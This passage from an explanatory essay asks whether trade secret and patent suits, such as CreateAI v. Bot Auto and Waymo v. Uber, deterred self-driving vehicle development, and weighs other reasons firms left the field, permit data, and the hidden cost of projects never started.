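Bot Auto's *Brief of Appellee* (2025) makes the technical difference sound even greater. It says eight people at Bot Auto used free software to build a computing platform in four months, while a similar one had taken 100 to 200 TuSimple employees more than a year. Hou testified that TuSimple's source code would be useless to him. Bot Auto also says it offered to let CreateAI inspect all of Bot Auto's source code, but CreateAI never looked. This is one side's account, and it exaggerates how new the technology was. The brief dates the transformer's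 public release to late 2022, but Google researchers had published the design in 2017, so TuSimple's engineers could have learned a lot about it before Hou left.

### Does fast change weaken trade secret suits?

If technology changes quickly, a former employee's knowledge of the old methods soon loses value, so a court should be less likely to find that a competitor used them. The lidar startup in the earlier example had a 25% chance of losing if it was sued. If rapid change cut that to 10%, its expected cost of litigation would fall from $2.7 million to $1.8 million, and its $2 million project would be worth starting after all.

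But rapid change also means that engineers who spend six months searching old emails may fall a generation behind. If this delay raised the cost of defence from $4 million to $5 million, the expected cost would be $2.1 million, and the startup would drop the project again.

Some trade secrets stay useful when the technology changes. Years of recorded driving can train a new network as well as an old one, and a list of the situations in which trucks nearly crashed is valuable whatever software they run. Fast progress can also attract suspicion. CreateAI's main evidence against Bot Auto was its speed, and Waymo had similarly pointed to the nine months in which Uber and Otto built a lidar. A startup that uses better tools to overtake its founder's old employer may be more likely to be sued, and may only be able to explain its progress in court.

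The ruling is a limited precedent. Brown points out that the court decided only whether Adrogué had abused her discretion in refusing a temporary injunction, and didn't hold that obsolete technology loses protection. The court also doubted that CreateAI had suffered harm that a royalty couldn't repair. CreateAI no longer ran trucks in the United States, so it had no American customers to lose. Waymo could make a much stronger argument about harm if a former executive started a competing taxi service.

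Bot Auto kept developing its trucks, but it had to defend itself for almost two years just to avoid a temporary order. It countersued, accusing CreateAI of bringing the case in bad faith. In May 2025 Adrogué dismissed some of Bot Auto's counterclaims because they mirrored CreateAI's own claims, according to the Texas Judicial Branch's *CreateAI Holdings f/n/a TuSimple Holding v. Bot Auto TX* (2025). A startup with equally good arguments but less money might not have reached the appeals court.

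### Why Uber gave up

Uber is the company that a lawsuit seems most likely to have driven out of self-driving research. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, less than three years after settling Waymo's lawsuit. It also invested $400 million in Aurora, so in effect it paid a competitor to take the unit, and it received a stake of about 26% in return.

Other events explain the sale better. On 18 March 2018, five weeks after the settlement, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching her phone and that Uber had done too little to manage the risk. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. It closed its Arizona operation, let its California permit lapse, and in July ended its truck programme.

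Uber's technology was also well behind Waymo's. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. The companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but differences in counting can't explain most of a gap that large. The lawsuit may have contributed to the gap by depriving Uber of the head of its programme and taking up a lot of its engineers' time. But Waymo's project was already about six years old when Uber started its own in 2015.

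Uber sold its self-driving unit partly because of the cost. The unit lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so selling it would have made sense even if Waymo had never sued. In 2018 Uber spent $457 million on research into self-driving cars and other new technology, such as flying taxis. That was nearly twice the value of the shares it gave Waymo, and it had to spend such sums every year. After the pandemic began, its ride-hailing bookings were down 75% in the second quarter of 2020. Uber laid off about a quarter of its staff and was under pressure to show investors a profit.

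Investors were still willing to fund Uber's self-driving unit after the lawsuit. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in it, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. They knew about the settlement and the death in Tempe, but may not have known the independent expert's findings about Uber's software, which Uber disclosed only in November 2019. The risk of a redesign or a licence fee to Waymo may have lowered the price Aurora was willing to pay for the unit, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

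Other companies left for reasons that had little to do with patents or trade secrets. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in 2022, when Ford decided that profitable driverless cars were still a long way off. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. In its brief, Bot Auto blames TuSimple's collapse on a crash, shareholder lawsuits, a national security investigation, infighting and the loss of its manufacturing partner, Navistar. Bot Auto was a rival of TuSimple and had good reason to dwell on its failures.

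Regulation affected where companies worked, and so which ones appear in California's permit records. California did not allow self-driving vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, and truck developers such as Kodiak and Bot Auto tested in Texas instead. California DMV (2025) proposed removing the ban, and the state changed its rules in April 2026 (The Robot Report, *California lawmakers open the gate for autonomous trucks in the state*, 2026). Someone counting only California's permits might have mistaken the missing truck companies for evidence of a chilling effect.

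### The market in 2026

By 2026 a few companies were running driverless services and many others had left the field. Waymo is the clear leader among American driverless taxi services, with hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, and it raised $16 billion in February 2026. Tesla and Zoox have smaller services, and Aurora runs driverless trucks in Texas.

Several former defendants are still in the field. California DMV (2025) listed 30 companies with permits to test with a safety driver in March 2025, including Tesla, WeRide, and two companies Tesla had sued, Aurora and Zoox. Uber was not on the list, but it now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars, including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta.

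The driverless car market has one leader and few challengers, probably because the cars cost billions of dollars to develop and most attempts fail. Critics of patent and trade secret suits would also expect this pattern, but dozens of companies entered after 2017, and most of those that left had run out of money, customers or confidence in the technology.

### Projects that nobody started

All this evidence is about companies that existed. It leaves out the startups that Walker Smith warned would never enter, because those don't apply for test permits, raise money or appear in court.

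The number of companies with a California permit rose from 27 to 62 in the two years to February 2019, but a boom can hide a large chilling effect because the DMV's figures don't include companies that stayed out for fear of lawsuits. Suppose 80 companies would have had permits without that fear. The lawsuits would then have kept out 18, more than a fifth of the 80.

The people involved have little reason to leave a record. An engineer who considers leaving Waymo can consult a lawyer in confidence, and if she stays, her employer may never know. An investor who turns down a startup because of its founder's old job will usually say that it isn't the right fit. A manager who rejects an applicant from a litigious competitor has good reason not to write down why. Each of them might also have made the same decision without any threat of a lawsuit, and may not be sure afterwards what the deciding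 reason was.

Any projects the lawsuits deterred also probably differ from those that went ahead. Aurora, Kodiak and Bot Auto had well-known founders and investors who could pay for lawyers. Under the model of litigation costs, the threat of a suit deters small teams with modest projects first, and their absence would barely change a count of test miles. The loss to research might be greater if those teams would have tried unusual ideas.

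Restrictions on lawful hiring are occasionally documented. Aurora's promise not to recruit from Tesla for a year is public only because Tesla sued and Korosec saw the settlement. If Aurora had instead stopped calling Tesla's engineers after receiving a threatening letter, the effect on hiring would have been the same, but there would be no public record of it.
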